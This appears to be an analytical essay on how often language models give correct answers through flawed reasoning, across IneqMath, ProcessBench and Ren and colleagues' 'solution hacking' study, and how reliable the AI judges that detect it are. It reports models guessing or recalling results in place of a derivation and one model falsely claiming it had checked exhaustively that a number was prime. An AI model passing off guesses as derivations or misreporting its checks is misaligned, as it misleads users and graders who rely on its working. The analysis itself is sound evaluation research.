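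The instructions ask the model for "clear, rigorous, and logically sound steps". One judge model then checks the final answer, and four more each look for a single kind of flaw:

- a general conclusion drawn from a few examples, which Sheng and colleagues call a toy case
- a logical gap, such as a missing step or an unsupported claim
- a decimal approximation where the argument needs an exact value
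- an arithmetic mistake

A solution counts towards overall accuracy only if it passes all five judges. The flawed share therefore follows from two published figures:

$$\text{flawed share} = \frac{\text{answer accuracy} - \text{overall accuracy}}{\text{answer accuracy}}$$

OpenAI's o1 had an answer accuracy of 62.5% and an overall accuracy of 8.0%, which gives a flawed share of 87%. The paper's headline drop of up to 65.5% is in percentage points and comes from Grok 3 mini, which fell from 71.5% to 6.0% and so had a flawed share of 92%. Averaged over the models in the main results, answer accuracy was 43.0% and overall accuracy was 5.0%, so about 88% of all the correct answers failed at least one of the step judges.

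Most of the flaws were failures to justify something. Across all solutions, whether the final answer was right or wrong, the judges found logical gaps in 85%, reliance on toy cases in 60%, improper approximations in 27% and arithmetic mistakes in 7%. For example, GPT-4.1 was asked to compare two expressions in a, b and c. It found that they were equal when a = b = c = 1 and that the left side was smaller when the values were 1, 4 and 16. After a few more tests it answered ≤, which is correct, but it gave no argument for the cases it hadn't tried.

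o4-mini's mistake on another problem is easier to miss. Five positive numbers a, b, c, d and e add up to 5, and the model has to find the maximum of abc + bcd + cde + dea + eab. It noted that the expression stays the same when the letters shift round by one place, concluded that all five numbers must be equal at the maximum, and got 5. That is the right answer, but the symmetry doesn't force it. The sum ab + bc + cd + de + ea has the same symmetry and also equals 5 when all the numbers are 1, yet it gets close to 6.25 when a and b are both nearly 2.5 and the rest are nearly zero. As with crossing out the 6s in 16/64, the rule gives the right answer here and fails on a close relative.

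Both examples suggest why the flawed share is so high on this benchmark. A model can often find a constant or a sign by trying values, which wouldn't be enough for a proof. In many inequalities of this kind, the extreme case occurs when all the variables are equal, so a model can substitute 1 for each and get the answer.

Lucky guessing is a much weaker explanation. The average accuracies imply a flawed share of 86% on relation problems and 91% on bound problems. If guesses were inflating the flawed share, it should be clearly higher on relation problems, because picking at random would solve one in six of them and practically no bound problems.

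Arithmetic mistakes were the rarest type. In one case, GPT-4o had to compare a² + b² + c² + 4abc/3 with 13/3, where a, b and c are the sides of a triangle and add up to 3. It chose a good method but computed (1/2)³ as 1/6 instead of 1/8. With that error, the method shows only that the expression is at least 77/18, just short of the 78/18 (13/3) needed. GPT-4o wrote 79/18 instead, and so reached the correct answer, ≥. The expert comment in the paper mentions the first error and attributes the correct answer to coincidence. The second error makes that less certain. It may have been a slip that happened to help, or the model may already have been biased toward ≥ and produced a number that fit.

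### Can the judges be trusted?

Sheng and colleagues compared their judges with human labels on 80 solutions. The answer judge made no mistakes. The judges for toy cases, logical gaps and approximations agreed with the humans 91%, 96% and 96% of the time, but the arithmetic judge agreed only 71% of the time. In one failure, it didn't extract the line containing the mistake, so it never checked that line. A single judge asked to look for every kind of flaw agreed poorly with the humans, so the researchers used a separate judge for each.

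Splitting the check among four step judges gives a sound solution four chances to be wrongly flagged. If each judge independently flagged 5% of sound solutions, about 19% of sound solutions would fail at least one check. Assuming the judges missed no flawed solutions, a measured flawed share of 89% would then correspond to a true share of about 86%, and a measured share of 29% to only about 13%. The very high shares on IneqMath would therefore remain high even with a fair number of false alarms, but false alarms could account for much of the lower ones.

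The paper also contains an example of the opposite error. To show that hints help, Sheng and colleagues gave o4-mini a relevant theorem and printed the resulting solution, marked as correct. The problem is to find the largest lower bound for the same triangle expression as before, a² + b² + c² + 4abc/3. The model shows that a² + b² + c² is at least 3 and that abc is at most 1, and concludes that the expression is at least 3 + 4/3 = 13/3.

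The answer is right, but the argument isn't valid. Knowing that abc is *at most* 1 gives an upper bound on 4abc/3, and the proof needs a lower bound. If the coefficient were 4 instead of 4/3, the same steps would "prove" that the expression is at least 7, yet sides of 1.45, 1.45 and 0.1 give about 5.1. In the comment beside the solution, the expert nevertheless says that it leads rigorously to the correct constant. All four step judges could easily miss this flaw, because it isn't a toy case, an approximation or an arithmetic mistake, and no step is obviously missing. One example can't show how common such misses are, but it does show that human experts can also approve an invalid derivation when its answer is correct.

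Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025) found in *Brains vs. Bytes* that leading models fell well short of solving challenging olympiad problems and often failed to tell correct reasoning from clearly flawed solutions. This is a further reason for caution about automatic grading at this level.

### Similar answer scores, different working

The public IneqMath leaderboard has since added newer models and runs with a larger output limit. The original limit was 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and some reasoning models used it up before reaching an answer. Within that limit, Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 14 of the 200 answers right, and two of those 14 solutions were flawed. That share, 14%, would be among the lowest on the leaderboard, but it is based on very few solutions. With 30,000 tokens, the model got 136 answers right, and 36% of those solutions were flawed.

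With the larger limits, some models with similar answer accuracy have very different flawed shares. o1 answered 68.0% of the problems correctly and GPT-5 answered 66.5%, but only 7.5% of o1's solutions were both correct and free of detected flaws, compared with 47.0% of GPT-5's. Their flawed shares are therefore 89% and 29%. Grok 4 had the highest answer accuracy on the leaderboard, 76.0%, and a flawed share of 89%. Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and o3-pro were close to GPT-5, at 30% and 33%. These three models each had fewer than 140 correct answers, which is too few to rank them reliably.

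These comparisons use the same problems and judges, so the difference must lie in the models or in what they write down. The second is possible because the judges see only the models' write-ups, not their full working. This could matter a lot for Grok 4, since the logical-gap judge flagged 86% of its solutions.

It is less convincing for o1. The toy-case judge flagged 143 of o1's 200 solutions. Only 64 of the 200 had a wrong answer, so the judge must have flagged at least 79 of the 136 with a correct answer. If the judge is right, o1 used a few examples to justify a general claim in at least 58% of its correct answers, which is a different flaw from leaving out a line of algebra.

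GPT-5's flaws look different. Of its 200 solutions, the toy-case judge flagged only 9, the approximation judge 13 and the arithmetic judge 4. GPT-5 had 39 flawed solutions with correct answers, so at least 13 of them had no detected flaw except a logical gap. Strict grading is a more plausible explanation for those, and GPT-5's flawed share is also low enough that false alarms could make up much of it.

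Other changes that raised answer accuracy did little to improve the reasoning. Sheng and colleagues found that larger models got more answers right but produced hardly any more solutions that passed every judge. Raising o1's token limit from 5,000 to 40,000 left its overall accuracy at about 8%.

The newest models on the leaderboard date from August 2025. GPT-5's results differ greatly from o1's, though the two models were released less than a year apart, so these figures are not a safe guide to models released since.

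More recently, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied intermediate mistakes in *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*. They look for the places in a solution where a model is unsure by slightly disturbing the numbers that represent the earlier text inside the model and seeing which later words become less likely. For their main test, they collected 300 responses with wrong steps from each of three small open models on MATH, and another 300 from each on a set of logic puzzles. They remark in passing that a response with wrong steps can still end in the correct answer, "although uncommon", but they don't report what share of correct answers rest on flawed reasoning.

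The share of flawed solutions that reach the correct answer can be much lower than the share of correct answers that rest on flawed reasoning, because the two have different denominators. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the paper's models, correctly answered 33% of a sample of precalculus problems from MATH. Suppose that, per 100 solutions, 8 of the 33 with correct answers were flawed, or 24%. The other 67 have wrong answers and presumably contain a wrong step too. Only 8 of the 75 flawed solutions, or 11%, would then end in the correct answer.

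### Problems or criteria?

The table compares the flawed shares. The IneqMath shares are calculated from the published accuracies, which for the three reasoning models come from the run with the larger token limit.

| Study | Models | Problems | Grader | What counts as a flaw | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewkowycz and colleagues | Minerva 62B | MATH | Researchers | Incomplete or incorrect reasoning | 8% |
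| Zheng and colleagues | 12 Qwen and Llama models | GSM8K | 3 to 5 experts | Any error, including a missing justification that affects validity | 3.5% |
| Zheng and colleagues | 10 of the 12 | MATH | Same | Same | 18.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues | 8 of the 12 | OlympiadBench | Same | Same | 32.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues | 8 of the 12 | Omni-MATH | Same | Same | 51.8% |
| Sheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B | Olympiad-level inequalities | 4 judge models | Toy case, logical gap, approximation or arithmetic mistake | 94% |
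| IneqMath leaderboard | o1 | Same | Same | Same | 89% |
| IneqMath leaderboard | Grok 4 | Same | Same | Same | 89% |
| IneqMath leaderboard | GPT-5 | Same | Same | Same | 29% |

The rise from 3.5% to 51.8% within ProcessBench mostly reflects differences between the problems. The annotators had the same instructions for all four sets, and the rate rose for each model separately. Both MATH figures come from the same problem set, so the gap between them has more to do with which problems the models solved, how the readers judged the solutions and how few solutions the Minerva team read.

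The increase from Omni-MATH to IneqMath is the hardest to interpret because both the problems and the criteria differ. The choice of models doesn't explain it, since Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen2.5-7B contributed solutions to both benchmarks. On Omni-MATH, the overall flawed share was about half and no model stood out, while on IneqMath these two models had flawed shares of 94% and 91%.

Some of that increase surely comes from the format, which lets a model find the answer by trying values. An expert reading for ProcessBench would presumably reject a general claim that rests on two examples, just as the toy-case judge does. But ProcessBench's instructions count a missing justification as an error only if it affects whether the solution is valid, while IneqMath's logical-gap judge also flags vague derivations. That judge passed only 5% of Qwen2.5-72B's solutions, although 95% of them had no detected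 arithmetic mistake. How much of the 94% would remain under ProcessBench's rules depends on how many of those gaps an expert would consider serious, which the published accuracies don't show.

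## Why does the flawed share grow with harder problems and more attempts?

The flawed share can rise for two reasons. Flawed successes can become more common, or sound solutions can become rarer. Let s be the chance that one attempt produces a sound solution, and l the chance that it produces a flawed-but-correct one. All other attempts end in a wrong answer. Then

$$\text{flawed share} = \frac{l}{s+l}$$

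Suppose a model has the same l, 0.02, on three problems of increasing difficulty.

| Problem | s | l | Accuracy | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.90 | 0.02 | 92% | 2% |
| Hard | 0.10 | 0.02 | 12% | 17% |
| Very hard | 0.02 | 0.02 | 4% | 50% |

In a thousand attempts per problem, the model produces 20 flawed successes on each, while the number of sound solutions falls from 900 to 100 to 20. The flawed share is also higher for a weak model than for a strong one on the same problem, since the weak model has a lower s.

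### Does l stay the same on harder problems?

There is a good reason to expect l to rise. An attempt has to go wrong before it can succeed by luck, and more attempts go wrong on hard problems. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, separate the two effects by giving the symbol β to the chance that a flawed chain of thought still ends in the correct answer. If sound reasoning always leads to the correct answer, then

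$$l = (1-s)\,\beta$$

On the easy problem above, 10% of all attempts are flawed and 2% of all attempts are flawed but succeed anyway, so β is 0.2. On the very hard problem, those figures are 98% and 2%, so β is about 0.02. Keeping l constant therefore assumed that flawed attempts became a tenth as likely to succeed. If β had stayed at 0.2, the flawed share would have risen from 2% to 64% and then 91%.

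Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) give some evidence on this in *Large Language Monkeys*. They ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct 10,000 times on each of 128 GSM8K problems and grouped the problems by how often the model got them right. They then took several problems from each group, read three correct-answer solutions to each, and checked whether the reasoning was valid (they call valid reasoning "faithful"). The last column shows what a constant l of 0.02 would predict.

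| Accuracy on the problem | Flawed solutions | Flawed share | Prediction if l = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75–100% | 0 of 30 | 0% | 2–3% |
| 25–75% | 2 of 30 | 7% | 3–8% |
| 10–25% | 3 of 30 | 10% | 8–20% |
| 0–10% | 1 of 12 | 8% | 20% or more |

The first three rows fit a constant l quite well. Based on the last row, l may be lower on the hardest problems, but one flawed solution in 12 is compatible with a true share of up to 38%. The table shows no sign of l rising with difficulty, although even the hardest GSM8K problems are fairly easy.

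### Many attempts at each problem

Researchers often let a model try each problem many times and report pass@N, the fraction of problems for which at least one of N attempts has the correct final answer. If the attempts are independent and every problem has the same s and l,

$$\text{pass@}N = 1-(1-s-l)^N$$

If a model never produces a sound solution (s = 0) but reaches the correct answer by luck once in a hundred attempts (l = 0.01), its pass@N with 256 attempts is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. Even a program that picked AIME answers at random from 0 to 999 would get about 23% of the problems right within 256 attempts and 64% within 1,024.

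Most benchmarks contain some problems the model can solve properly and some it can't. Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy problems with s = 0.5 and 50 hard ones with s = 0, and l = 0.01 for all of them.

| Attempts per problem | Problems with a correct answer | Of these, problems with no sound solution | Share with no sound solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 1 | 4% |
| 16 | 57 | 7 | 13% |
| 256 | 96 | 46 | 48% |

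A model solves most easy problems within a few attempts, so later attempts add successes mainly on hard problems, where correct answers more often rest on flawed reasoning. The flawed share therefore rises even though the model reasons no worse on later attempts. This may be why Lewkowycz and colleagues estimated a flawed share of about 30% among selected pass@256 successes for Minerva, compared with 8% for single attempts.

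Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same pattern in code. They had models write up to 200 programs for each task, kept the first that passed the benchmark's standard tests, and ran it on a much larger set of tests. As they allowed more attempts, more of the accepted programs failed the larger set. They attribute this to the mix of tasks, most of which were either very easy or very hard for a given model. The increase was steep for Llama-3.1-70B but gradual for the Code Llama models, and they found no intuitive reason for the difference.

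Weaker models also had a larger share of their accepted programs fail the larger test set. Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well. That may be true, but a lower s would produce the same result even if l were the same. The comparison with mathematics is also loose, because a program that fails the larger test set is a wrong answer that a weak test accepted.

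### What if the attempts are correlated?

Brown and colleagues generate each attempt separately, so one attempt at a problem can't influence the next. Results are still correlated across a benchmark because problems differ in how often the model gets them right. If the first attempt at a problem succeeds, the problem is probably one the model gets right relatively often, so the second attempt is more likely to succeed too.

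This can make an enormous difference to pass@N. Here are three ways for l to average 0.01 across a benchmark when there are no sound solutions:

| How flawed successes are spread | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| l = 0.01 on every problem | 1% | 92% |
| l = 0.1 on a tenth of the problems, 0 on the rest | 1% | 10% |
| l = 1 on a hundredth of the problems, 0 on the rest | 1% | 1% |

So 256 attempts could yield at most 92% with an average l of 0.01, and they yield less if l varies between problems. In practice, success rates vary widely. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report that Qwen2.5-7B got 10.2% of a set of Omni-MATH problems right on a single attempt. If every problem had a 10.2% chance of success, the model would be practically certain to get all of them right at least once in 256 attempts, but it did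 so for only 69.1%.

The spread of flawed successes across problems could also help show what causes them. Random guesses should occasionally succeed on almost any problem with a short answer, so they would keep adding flawed successes on new problems as N grows. A repeatable shortcut, such as trying a = b = c = 1 in an inequality, would succeed only on the problems it fits, usually within the first few attempts, so extra attempts would add few new ones.

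### Is there usually a sound solution among the attempts?

The 92% calculation assumes that s is zero. Yue and colleagues tested this assumption by reading a model's correct-answer solutions to the hardest problems it had solved, those with an accuracy above zero but below 5%. On GSM8K, 24 of 25 such problems had at least one sound solution. On AIME 2024, 5 of 6 did, excluding one problem that the readers found ambiguous. Before the AIME check, they had also removed 12 of the 30 problems because the model occasionally got them right with no working. Lucky guesses are most likely on those problems, so the result probably doesn't hold for the full set.

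One of the solutions they print as an example of correct reasoning also contains two mistakes. In a town of 900 people, everyone owns candy hearts, 195 own a diamond ring, 367 own golf clubs and 562 own a garden spade. Exactly 437 people own two of these things and 234 own three. The problem asks how many own all four. If X is that number, a correct solution is

$$900 = 2024 - 437 - 2\times 234 - 3X = 2024 - 905 - 3X = 1119 - 3X$$

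which gives X = 73. After several failed attempts that it withdrew, the model wrote 1924 instead of 2024 for the total number of possessions, and 805 instead of 905 for the amount to subtract. Both numbers are 100 too low, so the difference is still 1119 and the answer is still 73. ProcessBench's annotators would presumably mark this solution as flawed. If the readers accepted others like it, they overestimated how many problems had a sound solution.

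A larger but less reliable check suggests the opposite. Wen and colleagues used a judge model to check up to 1,024 attempts per AIME problem and found that flawed solutions inflated the pass@N of a model without reasoning training.

### Choosing one solution from many

A model may generate 256 solutions to a problem, but a user needs only one. In their study of false positives, Wang and colleagues tested several ways of choosing that solution. They had people check the chosen solutions because GPT-4o and two open models were poor at finding the flaws. Their main experiments used three general Llama models (3, 8 and 70 billion parameters) and three Qwen2.5-Math models (1.5, 7 and 72 billion). The problems were 100 from MATH, all 90 from the 2022 to 2024 AIME, and 100 from Omni-MATH.

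In the simplest method, best-of-N, the model writes N complete solutions, and a reward model (a second model trained to score solutions) picks the highest-scoring one. Weighted voting adds up the scores of all solutions with the same answer, picks the answer with the highest total, and sends the annotators the highest-scoring solution with that answer. Two tree-search methods build solutions step by step and use a process reward model to decide which partial solutions to continue.

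Accuracy generally rose with N under every method, whether a script checked only the final answer or people also checked the steps. The two accuracies differed at every N, as one would expect from a reward model that recognises correct answers but not flawed reasoning. If s is 0.20 and l is 0.05 on every problem, a single attempt has an automatic accuracy of 25% and a checked accuracy of 20%. With enough attempts, a reward model that always picks a correct answer would raise the automatic accuracy to 100%, but one in five of its choices would still be flawed, so the checked accuracy would be 80%. The gap would grow from 5 to 20 points while the flawed share stayed at 20%. To lower the flawed share, the reward model would have to score sound solutions higher than flawed ones with the same answer.

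For Qwen2.5-Math-72B on AIME, the flawed share was substantially higher for pass@N than for best-of-N. Pass@N counts a problem as solved even if only one attempt in 256 reached the correct answer, and such problems are likely to have a low s. Best-of-N counts it only if the reward model picks that attempt. Wang and colleagues conclude that automatic pass@N overstates what even a perfect selector could achieve. They don't explain which solutions the annotators read when many solutions reached the correct answer, though a problem with one flawed and one sound solution should still count as solved under pass@N.

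The wording of a question can raise β, as two of the four flawed solutions that Wang and colleagues print show. One question asks for the units digit of a tower of powers of 24. The model built a tower with far too few levels, but the units digit is 6 either way. The answer to the other question depends only on the whole-number part of a sum. The model calculated the sum as about 3.3 when it is about 3.8. Neither error changed the answer, but the annotators must have considered both too serious to ignore.

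### Three models on the same 90 problems

Wang and colleagues plot most of their flawed shares in charts and give exact figures for only two models, both small Qwen2.5-Math models on AIME with N = 256. Developers had trained one of them, Oat-Zero, with a reward that depended only on the final answer. The final version of the paper also has a small test of a long-reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, with weighted voting over 64 attempts. (The earlier version by Wang and colleagues left out long-reasoning models altogether.) The published rates correspond to these counts:

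| Model | Correct answers out of 90 | Sound | Flawed | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Oat-Zero | 27 | 20 | 7 | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 25 | 21 | 4 | 16% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 69 | 67 | 2 | 3% |

The difference between the last two rows comes mostly from s. The long-reasoning model had 67 sound solutions, compared with 21, and 2 flawed ones, compared with 4. If the number of flawed solutions had stayed at 4, the flawed share would still have dropped from 16% to about 6%. The long-reasoning model's 3% share may be too low, because the annotators read only the final write-ups, many of which left out so much that the steps were hard to verify. In both flawed cases, the longer working before the write-up was correct.

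The two small models had nearly the same accuracy, so s alone can't explain the difference between their flawed shares. Wang and colleagues suggest that rewarding only final answers may have made the reasoning worse. That is plausible, but the difference between 7 flawed solutions out of 27 and 4 out of 25 could easily be due to chance. Oat-Zero's lead disappears when only sound solutions are counted.

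The comparison between general and mathematical models is stronger evidence of a difference in l. On AIME, the general models had higher flawed shares whether their accuracy was higher or lower. Since

$$l = \text{flawed share} \times \text{accuracy}$$

a model that has both a higher flawed share and a higher accuracy must also have a higher l. Wang and colleagues found that the general models skipped steps and made logical errors more often. In one example, Llama-3.1-70B announced seven steps, carried out none of the calculations, and gave the correct answer, 245.

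Qwen2.5-Math-72B's flawed share also rose with difficulty, from MATH to AIME to Omni-MATH. The greater room for mistakes in long solutions does not seem to fully explain this rise, because its flawed solutions were shorter on Omni-MATH than on AIME even though the flawed share was higher. Its flawed solutions were, however, longer than its correct-answer solutions in general, by about 63% on MATH.

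### Which increases need another explanation?

The flawed share can increase with N even if l stays the same, as long as the benchmark contains problems that the model can rarely or never solve properly. A weaker model can also have a higher flawed share just because its s is lower.

The flawed share rises too steeply across ProcessBench, from 3.5% on GSM8K to 51.8% on Omni-MATH, for l to be constant. The ratio of flawed to sound solutions increases about thirtyfold. With l constant, if s was 0.90 on GSM8K, it would have to be 0.03 on Omni-MATH, for an accuracy of about 6%. That is too low, because Qwen2.5-7B scored 10% on Omni-MATH problems before reinforcement learning and about 25% afterwards in Yue and colleagues' tests.

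If accuracy on Omni-MATH were 25%, l would be about 0.13, compared with 0.03 on GSM8K. But β would have fallen from about 33% to 15%, so there would be more flawed successes only because many more attempts were flawed. These figures are rough, since ProcessBench didn't sample its solutions in proportion to the models' accuracy, but they show that even this rise doesn't require flawed reasoning to have become more successful.

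The difference between o1 and GPT-5 on IneqMath does need another explanation. Both models got about two-thirds of the answers right, but l was about 0.60 for o1 and 0.20 for GPT-5.

To show that l rises with difficulty, researchers would need to report accuracy and the flawed share for the same model, problems and graders. They could then calculate l and β = l/(1 − s) at each level of difficulty. If l rose while β stayed constant, the model would be failing to reason soundly more often. A rise in β would be more worrying, because it would mean that the model had become better at reaching correct answers without sound reasoning. The answer format would have to stay the same, since offering four multiple-choice options raises β on its own. People would not have to read more solutions, because the calculation needs only the accuracy and a sample of the correct-answer solutions. The model would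 have to make more attempts, however, since at 4% accuracy it needs about 2,500 to produce 100 correct answers.

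## How often does it happen in science, medicine and other expert fields?

Ren and colleagues report the accuracy and flawed share of eleven recent models on the same hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. These two figures give l, the chance of a flawed success, for each model.

The flaw they count, using their three questions about the skill a problem is meant to test, is "solution hacking", in which the model searches, guesses or recalls at the essential step. In physics, 66% of the hacks were guessed formulas, and in chemistry 60% were guessed answers. Numerical search, enumeration and extrapolation from a few cases made up about a quarter of the hacks in mathematics but at most 7% in the other two subjects. (These types are rough. On 67 solutions that both an expert and an early version of the judge flagged, the two chose the same type less than half the time.)

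One physics problem is to find the shape of a hanging elastic rope whose natural length is zero. The model got stuck on the tension, recalled that the shape is a parabola, and added a two-line justification. The answer is correct, and a valid derivation takes only about two lines. If u labels the pieces of the rope and r(u) is the position of each piece, the tension is k r′(u), so the forces balance when k r″(u) is constant and vertical. The horizontal position is then linear in u and the height is quadratic, which gives a parabola. Ren and colleagues don't print the model's two lines, so it is unclear whether they contained this argument or something vaguer.

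In a chemistry problem, the model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulphate, checked that the figure matched, and stopped. It never calculated the figures for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%), which would have ruled both out. The numerical search for six consecutive primes, by contrast, did settle the answer, so a hack can be a valid argument.

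Ren and colleagues ran a checker that looks for faulty steps, as in ProcessBench, on 109 hacked and 117 clean solutions, all with correct answers. It flagged 85% of the hacks, but it also flagged 53% of the clean solutions for local slips. If a fifth of a model's correct answers were hacks, this checker would flag about 60% of its correct answers, so counting every flagged solution instead of only the hacks could triple the reported rate.

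### All solutions or only correct ones?

The judges flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% to olympiad-level problems, and 37.4% to Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very hard expert-written questions. These percentages include solutions with wrong answers, even though the paper's formal definition of a hack requires a correct one, so they aren't the share of correct answers that rest on flawed reasoning. For example, a model that guesses on an HLE question and gets it wrong still raises the 37.4%.

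The models also differ between levels, since only strong models produced the textbook solutions, while the two harder levels include much weaker ones. With only the newest model from each family, the rate still rises steeply, from 2.2% to 16.1% to 26.3%. The higher figures probably describe only the six models that Ren and colleagues tested first, although the paper attributes them to all eleven. In mathematics, the eleven models' rates average about 35%, but the paper reports 38.3% and 41.3% for the two harder levels, and a combined rate should fall between those two. The first six models, which include the three weakest, average 41%.

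Under Ren and colleagues' criterion, the flawed share, meaning the share of credited answers that are hacks, ranges from 8.2% to 44.1%. The last column of the table, l, is accuracy minus derivation-adjusted accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Hacks among all solutions | Hacks among correct answers | Correct but hacked, per 100 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 22.0% | 21.0% | 10.1 |
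| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 12.3% | 11.0% | 5.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 22.7% | 23.9% | 10.9 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 17.7% | 17.8% | 8.1 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 44.0% | 14.1% | 8.2% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 20.9% | 21.2% | 8.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 20.5% | 19.5% | 7.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 38.2% | 23.7% | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 35.7% | 19.0% | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 50.3% | 28.8% | 4.5 |
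| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 60.4% | 44.1% | 4.4 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that weaker models inflate their scores more. This is true as a proportion of each model's score, but much of the effect comes from weaker models having fewer correct answers. GPT-4.1 has by far the highest flawed share, at 44.1%, because it had very few other correct answers. It gained only 4.4 points from hacks, less than eight of the other ten models did. If it had kept those 4.4 points and matched GPT-5.5's 38.0% rate of accepted correct solutions, its flawed share would have been 10%. The 44.1% is also imprecise, since it corresponds to about 15 of 34 correct answers, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 30% to 60%.

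Weaker models hack more often when they fail to solve a problem properly. Of GPT-4.1's attempts that didn't end in an accepted correct solution, 64% were hacks, compared with 24% for Gemini. But only 7% of GPT-4.1's hacks reached the correct answer, compared with 46% of GPT-5.5's. Claude Opus 4.7's hacks were correct slightly more often than its other solutions (43% versus 42%). Many of these problems have open-ended answers, so blind guessing couldn't succeed nearly that often.

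The type of answer may also matter. Judges flagged 16% of solutions on PHYBench, a physics benchmark, and 42% on the mathematics part of HLE, although PHYBench is among the hardest sets. Ren and colleagues propose that integers and named objects are easier to guess and check than symbolic formulas, but call this only suggestive.

### Are these rates lower bounds?

The rates depend on a panel of three judge models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview. To calibrate the panel, Ren and colleagues collected 300 solutions written by the same three models. Twenty-one experts with PhDs labelled the solutions without seeing an earlier judge's verdicts. Each one was labelled by a single expert, who later reviewed their own labels, so the study did not measure how often two experts would disagree.

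The published percentages correspond to these counts, which cover 293 of the 300 solutions. The last column is the rate at which missed hacks and false alarms would cancel out.

| Subject | Hacks, according to experts | Hacks the panel caught | Clean solutions the panel flagged | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 45 of 98 | 34 (76%) | 9 of 53 (17%) | 41% |
| Physics | 26 of 98 | 15 (58%) | 7 of 72 (10%) | 19% |
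| Chemistry | 32 of 97 | 14 (44%) | 16 of 65 (25%) | 30% |
| All | 103 of 293 | 63 (61%) | 32 of 190 (17%) | 30% |

Ren and colleagues call all their rates lower bounds because the panel missed more hacks (40) than it raised false alarms (32). But hacks made up 35% of this sample, and the panel's misses would outnumber its false alarms only when hacks exceed about 30%. Ten of the eleven models have flawed shares below that level, so their rates may be overestimates.

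The sample probably inflates the break-even rate, however, because Ren and colleagues deliberately included extra solutions that their first judge, Gemini working mostly alone, had flagged. This exaggerates both the share of hacks that a judge catches and the share of clean solutions that it flags. In the labelled sample, the first judge's break-even rate is about 36%. It flagged only about 22% of the full set of solutions from the three models, and reweighting the labels to match lowers its break-even rate to 18%. The panel's rate should fall too, but the published figures don't show by how much.

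Ren and colleagues make a similar correction by applying the experts' labels separately to the solutions the first judge flagged and those it passed. This raises the estimated hack rate for the three models from 31% to 37% in mathematics, from about 13% to 22% in physics, and from about 21% to 38% in chemistry. This is decent evidence that the first judge undercounted hacks among all solutions. It doesn't establish whether the judge undercounted them among correct answers, since the paper gives no separate error rates for those, and judges tend to be more lenient when the answer is right. The 37.4% on HLE can therefore reasonably be called a lower bound, but Gemini's 8.2% can't safely be called one.

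The panel flagged 13 of the 603 solutions to textbook problems (2.2%). If it had wrongly flagged 17% of clean solutions, as it did on the labelled set, it would have flagged about 100. So it doesn't flag solutions indiscriminately, but its false alarms must become more common on harder problems. That would explain part of the rise from 2.2% to 37.4%, but a 17% false-alarm rate is too low to explain all of it.

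The experts also caught false claims that the first judge had taken on trust. In one solution, the model said it had checked exhaustively that a number was prime. The judge accepted this, but the expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1867.

The panel did worst in chemistry, where it flagged 44% of hacks and 25% of clean solutions, so a flag there is weak evidence that a solution is a hack. For the three panel models, the flawed share of correct answers was about 21% in mathematics, 16% in chemistry and 5% in physics. The chemistry figure is based on about 11 of 68 correct answers and an unreliable judge, and the physics figure on about 5 of 97. Ren and colleagues note that models often asserted formulas in physics, but the formulas were usually wrong and earned no credit.

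The voting rule makes the models harder to compare. No panel member judges its own solutions, so a hack verdict on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini requires both remaining judges to agree. For the other eight models, any two of the three judges are enough. Those eight are therefore easier to flag, which may partly explain Gemini's lead over Kimi-K3.

### Telling models not to take shortcuts

Ren and colleagues also tested whether instructions could reduce hacking by giving the three panel models the same olympiad-level and HLE problems with a standard prompt and with four stricter ones. The ban-list prompt forbids specific shortcuts. The necessity prompt requires proof that no other answer is possible. The guardrail prompt explains the grading rule but allows exhaustive search where that is the intended method. The pre-commit prompt requires the model to name its method first and label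 each key step as derived or guessed. All four stricter prompts let the model decline to answer.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Correct and not hacked | Correct but hacked | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.5% | 34.7% | 6.8% | 0% |
| Ban-list | 38.3% | 34.8% | 3.5% | 13.2% |
| Necessity | 37.6% | 34.1% | 3.5% | 16.5% |
| Guardrail | 39.8% | 35.1% | 4.7% | 13.1% |
| Pre-commit | 33.3% | 31.3% | 2.0% | 22.5% |

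With the pre-commit prompt, accuracy fell by 8.2 points. Accuracy without hacks fell by 3.4 points, about 40% of the total loss, although Ren and colleagues emphasise that it stayed almost unchanged. Most of the 3.4-point drop came from Claude Opus 4.7, whose accuracy without hacks fell from 41.2% to 33.0%, while Gemini's barely moved (43.2% to 42.6%). The ban-list and guardrail prompts removed a third to a half of the credited hacks with no such drop. Under the pre-commit prompt, the models mostly declined problems they would have got wrong, and wrong answers fell from 58.5% to 44.2%.

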